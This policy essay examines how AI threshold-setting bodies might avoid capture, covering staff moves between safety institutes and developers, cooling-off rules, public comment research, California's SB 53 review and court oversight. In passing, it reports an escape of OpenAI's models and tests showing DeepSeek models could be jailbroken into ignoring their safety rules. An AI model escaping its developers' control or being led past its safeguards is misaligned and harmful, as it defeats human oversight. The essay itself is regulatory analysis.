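Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under Kelly the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* now lists Kelly as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. There is no public evidence that Kelly favoured Anthropic, and the institute had a similar agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A developer might value Kelly's knowledge of testing, contacts in government or both, and the move alone doesn't show which.

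Advisers also move to industry. In August 2026 Anthropic hired Tino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its head of global affairs. He had co-led a 2025 study that helped inform AI legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. A cooling-off rule limited to regulators' staff wouldn't cover someone who had only advised on a law.

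A past job in industry can also lead to someone losing a public post. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor, but Burns was out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns after the White House realized Burns had worked for Anthropic. The department said it chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If the *Post* is right, the objection may have been to Anthropic in particular, since MeriTalk's summary doesn't mention OpenAI.

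Fall resigned a few months later. By early November the center, which had changed its name again, still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Two directors had left in quick succession, neither because of a term limit, and the center must have lost some institutional knowledge as a result.

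Britain's AI Security Institute has also changed leaders, though less chaotically. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior government job in 2025, and an interim director with a background in the intelligence services replaced him, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. By August 2026 the institute had appointed Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

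Some people leave without joining a developer. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, stepped down as the British institute's chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of American federal agencies and found that most continued their existing careers. But those officers mainly oversaw their own agencies' use of AI, so developers may have had less reason to recruit them than to recruit people who had tested their models. The individual moves were all newsworthy, so they don't show how often regulators' staff join developers.

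### What high pay does to a cooling-off rule

Shares make it harder to design a waiting period for people who come from developers. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest and become theirs to keep. Coxon, a researcher who resigned after four months over fears about AI's dangers, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that leaving with no vested equity removed any reason to talk up the company's value. Someone who had stayed for three years could wait another year before joining a panel and still own a large stake. Starting the waiting period when the person sells the shares would make more sense.

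Waiting can be very expensive for people who move from an agency to a developer. The engineer in the earlier example, who earns $200,000 at an agency and could earn $1 million at a developer, would lose $800,000 in salary during a one-year ban, assuming other work at the old pay. If the developer would also have granted $2 million in shares, and the share price doubles during the wait, a $2 million grant a year later would contain half as many shares, and the engineer would lose another $2 million.

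Few people would accept a strict ban on industry jobs in return for a panel seat that pays only for certain tasks. A government could compensate them, but replacing an $800,000 salary for all 60 members would cost $48 million, compared with $2.4 million for the three who read developers' documents. It would be reasonable to apply the ban only to those three.

Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results don't by themselves justify restricting where officials work next. Such restrictions can deter talented people from public service, and the prospect of a better job may make regulators work harder. deHaan and colleagues add that an agency that blocked these moves would probably have to pay more or accept weaker recruits.

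A narrower rule would let former panel members work for developers but bar them for two years from contacting the Commission about thresholds. An engineer who wanted to build models would lose almost nothing. Developers would have less reason to pay for contacts, so ambitious members would have more reason to improve their technical skills. But the rule wouldn't stop a member from favouring a higher threshold in the hope of an engineering job.

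That temptation would be weaker if experts could find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Platt (2021) notes that SEC lawyers can also join firms that sue companies, where a reputation for toughness is presumably an advantage. The nearest equivalents in AI might be insurers, independent testing companies and law firms that represent people harmed by AI systems, provided they don't depend on developers for most of their business.

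## Published reasons, public comment and review

Public reasoning means publishing the evidence, arguments, replies to comments and dissents behind a threshold decision. This can show outsiders, at least in part, whether the decision was sound. Conflict rules and fixed terms affect who takes part in the decision, but they don't give outsiders that information.

### What a revising body would have to publish

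A published list of the evidence lets outsiders look for what is missing. If an agency cites three tests of a model and a researcher knows of a fourth, the researcher can ask why it was left out. The list should name the supplier of each item, so that nobody has to discover years later that the source worked for the manufacturer, as happened with ACGIH's lead limits. A list of 200 references can still mislead, because it looks thorough even if the decision rested on one phone call.

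The strongest protection is probably for the panel to state its rule for moving the threshold before it sees the evidence. Suppose there are five plausible criteria, each with an independent 20% chance of supporting an unjustified increase. A panel that wanted an increase would have a 67% chance of finding at least one criterion that supported it, compared with 20% if it had committed to a single criterion beforehand. Developers could still lobby over the criterion, but they would have to do it before anyone knew which companies it would help.

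An expert body's replies to serious objections show whether it understood them. A captured body can answer weak objections at length and ignore strong ones, so critics should be able to see all the comments as well as the replies.

If the EU panel published only its conclusions, an opinion adopted by 31 votes to 29 would look the same as a unanimous one. A written dissent also helps outsiders decide what to examine, because its author has seen evidence that they haven't. However, members who want another term may hesitate to criticize the Commission under their own names. Publishing the vote count and an unsigned dissent would make them less exposed, though in a small group colleagues and officials would probably guess the author.

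A court or legislature also needs the dated record behind the published reasons, including drafts, meeting notes and the comments themselves. If a number appeared first in a developer's letter and then in the agency's next draft, a legislator would know to ask about it, though the sequence doesn't prove capture.

### A model statement of reasons

In the invented example below, an agency raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP under a law meant to cover only models that could cause catastrophic harm.

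| Statement | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The agency is raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP from 1 July. | Yes |
| In March last year it announced that it would do so only if independent laboratories found no dangerous capability in a random sample of at least 25 models between the two figures. | Yes, from the dated announcement |
| Developers reported 60 such models. | Partly, by comparing the list with outside estimates |
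| The agency drew 25 of them in a public lottery and names them in an annex. | Yes |
| Two laboratories tested all 25 and found no dangerous capability. | Partly, by repeating the tests on models that are open to the public |
| Developers' own tests of the other 35 also found none. | No |
| The agency would have made the same decision without those 35 results. | Yes, by applying the announced rule to the 25 |
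| Staff discussed the decision with developers 14 times and with other groups five times, as listed in an annex. | Partly, since anyone left off the list could say so |
| Two of the agency's nine board members voted against the increase, and their reasons follow. | Yes, if they are free to confirm it |
| The agency will review the threshold within 12 months. | Not until then |

A sceptic would worry most about the row on the other 35 models, because only developers hold the results. The next row makes that row much less important, because it shows that the decision follows from the rule even without anything developers reported about those models.

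Outside estimates of compute are rough, but they can expose a large omission in a developer's report. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI. If either company later reported none, the agency would have reason to ask why.

### Three objections and how the agency might reply

A safety group objects that dangerous models may fall below the new threshold. It points to DeepSeek's 2025 models, which were below 10^26 FLOP. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US government tests indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency replies that its laboratories tried to jailbreak every model in a random sample of 25 from the 60 models. If six of the 60 were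 dangerous, the sample would have missed all six only about 3% of the time. But the agency admits that if only two were dangerous, the sample would have missed both about 34% of the time, so it promises to test the other 35 within six months. Anyone can check the calculation and whether the agency keeps its promise.

A small developer objects that a threshold of 10^26 is still too low. Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes the general point in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) that drawing the line too broadly subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. The agency accepts this, but replies that it has no basis for raising the threshold further because it has tested no models above 10^26. It offers to test a random sample of such models next year if developers provide a complete list.

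An academic objects that developers may have left their worst models off the list of 60. The agency replies that it compared the list with public estimates, found four discrepancies and published the companies' explanations. It concedes that the comparison would not reveal a model that a company had trained in secret and used only internally. The concession weakens the case for the increase but makes the decision more credible, because the academic would have noticed the gap anyway.

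### Who takes part in public comment

An agency can reply only to the objections it receives, and businesses can usually afford to submit more of them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. The influence of business grew with its share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage.

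The findings don't show whether agencies gave in to businesses or learned from them. A company that must comply with a rule may be the first to notice that part of it is unworkable. But it is harder to defend the fact that no one else had influence, since people exposed to a risk presumably know something useful too.

Lobbying also takes place before and after the comment period. *Ex Parte* (2014) argues that interest groups often influence American rules before an agency publishes a proposal, by getting items onto the agenda and by keeping them off. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied the later stage by examining more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A threshold agency that published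 every comment but no records of its early meetings would leave out some of the most important contacts.

Wagner argues that openness can make information capture worse. American reformers in the 1970s opened rulemaking to the public, but nobody had to keep their submissions short or easy to understand. According to Wagner, an agency can also overwhelm its critics with long documents. A 900-page statement of reasons might therefore be less open than a nine-page one.

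### What commenters on AI rules cite

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this argument on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group. An AI model then extracted each comment's citations. In a test sample, it found 81% to 90% of the citations that people had marked.

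Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and governments, civil society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited more laws and government documents.

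Many commenters cited their own work, and businesses were not unusual in this. 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies or coalitions. About 42% of citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Businesses cited their own research less often than universities did, but 64% of their self-cited research was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

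Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That may be right, but their data can't show it, because Wagner's argument is about the total amount of material and the effort of reading it. Comparing comments of equal length removes one advantage of a company with a large legal staff. The study also left out supplementary attachments, and its "website" category could include a developer's own technical reports. Since many of the proposals never became rules, Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of the evidence changed a decision.

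The study suggests that developers' comments often rest on experience that nobody else can examine. An agency could ask for the documents behind any such claim it planned to rely on, and disregard the claim if the company refused. It would need to make the same request of civil society groups that mainly cite themselves.

### California's first review

The California Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions. It put a form on its website where anyone could comment on each of the three definitions. It said it would review only input received through the form before 1 June 2026.

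The form has some good features. A notice allows the department to share all the responses with the public, under the submitters' names. It also tells people not to include confidential information, so the department should have little reason to withhold anything. The statute's preference for definitions that outsiders can verify favours tests like training compute over a company's private assessment of its models.

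Commenters were instructed to leave out confidential material, so developers' most useful figures would have to reach the department some other way, if at all. The department asked for comments before it had proposed anything, so nobody could respond to its reasoning. The law requires the department to take input into account but doesn't require it to answer. Names and affiliations don't always reveal who paid for a comment.

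The early deadline is a more serious problem. The escape of OpenAI's models in July and METR's autumn findings on the speed of Anthropic's research bear on whether 10^26 is still the right figure, but neither could appear in a comment sent before June. The department can consider them itself, since it must assess recent evidence, but the public had no chance to say what they imply for the definitions.

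Neither the responses nor the report, which is not yet late, seem to have been published. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page in the state's register of reports owed to the legislature, listed no reports in August. Readers could check the report's account of the responses only if the department releases the responses as well.

Other advice has appeared since the form closed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, includes the question of which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. The report also discloses contributors' ties to AI developers, a practice the department could copy. According to its notes on contributors, one writer, Tino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

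Eight days later the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the department, published a report on AI safety. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends state safety standards for all AI companies and compulsory independent testing. The announcement names the four outside experts who advised on the report, so anyone can look into their backgrounds. If legislators adopted standards for every company, the definition of a frontier model would matter less.

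### Evidence that a body can't publish

The European Commission's regulation on the Scientific Panel requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", with exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception protects governments rather than companies, and it is vague enough that an official might use it to withhold an opinion that would embarrass a European developer. The regulation doesn't specify whether an exception covers only the sensitive sentences or the whole opinion, and it doesn't require the secretariat to announce that it has withheld one. It doesn't mention dissents, but the panel could provide for them in its rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

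The panel can use hearings to gather evidence it can quote. If at least three members request a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organize it, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. Developers could refuse to attend or say very little, but their absence would be on record.

California's SB 53 exempts developers' reports of serious safety incidents from the state's public records law, along with their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. If the department based a recommendation on these documents, a journalist could not obtain them through a records request.

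Four partial remedies would let outsiders learn more without exposing the secrets themselves.

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A public summary with ranges, such as "3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP" | The main findings and rough figures | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
| Cleared reviewers, who may read the secret evidence but had no part in the decision | Whether independent readers think the summary is fair | Whether the reviewers are right |
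| A list of withheld items, with a reason for each | How much is secret and why | What the items show |
| Publication after a delay | Eventually, the full evidence | Anything in time to affect the decision |

Cleared reviewers seem the most useful of these checks for threshold decisions, because every sentence in a summary can be accurate and the summary can still mislead. Anthropic's public statement about the speed of its research left out the uncertainty in the private version, and METR noticed because it had seen both. A revising body could likewise let two or three people see both versions and publish their opinion of its summary, including any disagreement. These reviewers would need to be independent of the body as well as of developers, since the body itself might have something to hide.

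The right remedy also depends on why the evidence is secret. Details of how a company trained a model in 2026 may have little commercial value by 2029, so delaying their publication would work well. Instructions that a model gave for making a weapon should stay secret indefinitely, so only cleared reviewers could check how the agency interpreted them.

### Reasons written after the choice

Officials can decide first and look for reasons afterwards, and their replies to comments may be part of this. Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while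 keeping their freedom to decide. An agency may have good grounds for rejecting a comment, but a long section of replies doesn't show that it was open to persuasion.

Internal documents can reveal whether a published reason was the real one. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Documents that emerged in litigation showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on and had sought out a department willing to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept his explanation because it "seems to have been contrived". The published reason was coherent on its face, and the challengers would probably have lost without the documents.

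Outsiders who have no such documents can compare a body's reasons across decisions. If an agency raised a threshold because compute had become cheaper, then the next year dismissed better training methods as too uncertain to justify lowering it, critics could ask why it demanded stronger evidence for one change than for the other. This comparison requires at least two decisions, and under a law that requires a review every two years, the second might come long after the first has caused harm.

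### What courts add

The conclusion of Carpenter and Moss's book, on the Tobin Project's website, lists judicial review and the public comment period among the defences that have apparently prevented the worst forms of capture. Judges usually can't say what the right threshold is, but they can make a body explain its decision and overturn the decision if the explanation is missing or makes no sense.

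EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for a delegated act. On complex technical questions, the EU courts intervene only if there is a "manifest error", but they do check that the evidence is accurate and complete enough to support the conclusion. In 2002, Pfizer lost a case it had brought over an antibiotic in animal feed, but the court held that EU institutions could depart from a scientific committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least a comparable scientific standard. If the courts applied the same principle to the Scientific Panel, the Commission would have to publish a serious technical answer if it raised the threshold against the panel's opinion.

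However, a court can hear a challenge only from someone entitled to sue. Member states can challenge a delegated act without showing that it affects them, but a safety group would probably face the same obstacle as the cities in the diesel case. Challenging a failure to act would be even harder, because Article 51 leaves the timing largely to the Commission.

American courts can set aside a federal rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a 1983 case brought by the insurer State Farm, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't at least require airbags. In 2024 the court suspended an air pollution plan largely because the EPA had probably failed to answer a concern raised in comments. A court could likewise set aside an official's decision to raise an AI threshold if the official hadn't responded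 to strong evidence that the newly exempt models were dangerous.

Judges are much more reluctant to overrule an agency on the science itself. The Supreme Court said in another 1983 case that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as it does in most AI threshold decisions. Since 2024 judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous federal statute means. A court might therefore interpret a phrase like "catastrophic risk" without deferring to the agency, but would probably accept a threshold of either 5 × 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP if the agency gave sensible reasons.

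Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the right to sue could favour developers. A company refused a higher threshold could argue that the refusal had cost it money. If the threshold were raised, the companies freed by the increase would have no reason to sue, and a safety group would have to show a concrete injury to itself or one of its members. The only likely challenger might be a rival that remained above the threshold. In California, a recommendation from the Department of Technology isn't binding, so a court would have little to review, and the legislature can ignore it without giving reasons.

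Legislators can fill some of that gap by paying attention. Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 federal rules and 1,444 comments in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) and found that attention from Congress, but not from the president, constrained interest groups' influence. A yearly hearing on the department's report would therefore be worth holding even in years when nobody proposed a bill.

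Wagner blames the courts for part of the overload. An agency that fears losing in court adds material to its record, and companies submit every argument they might later want to raise there. Wagner proposes, among other remedies, that judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups participated vigorously in making the rule, and less when one side dominated. A threshold increase that only developers had commented on would then get closer scrutiny. But opponents of a rule could stay away to weaken it, and developers could pay friendly groups to make participation look balanced. Judges could deal with the second tactic only if the agency had asked commenters to disclose their funders.
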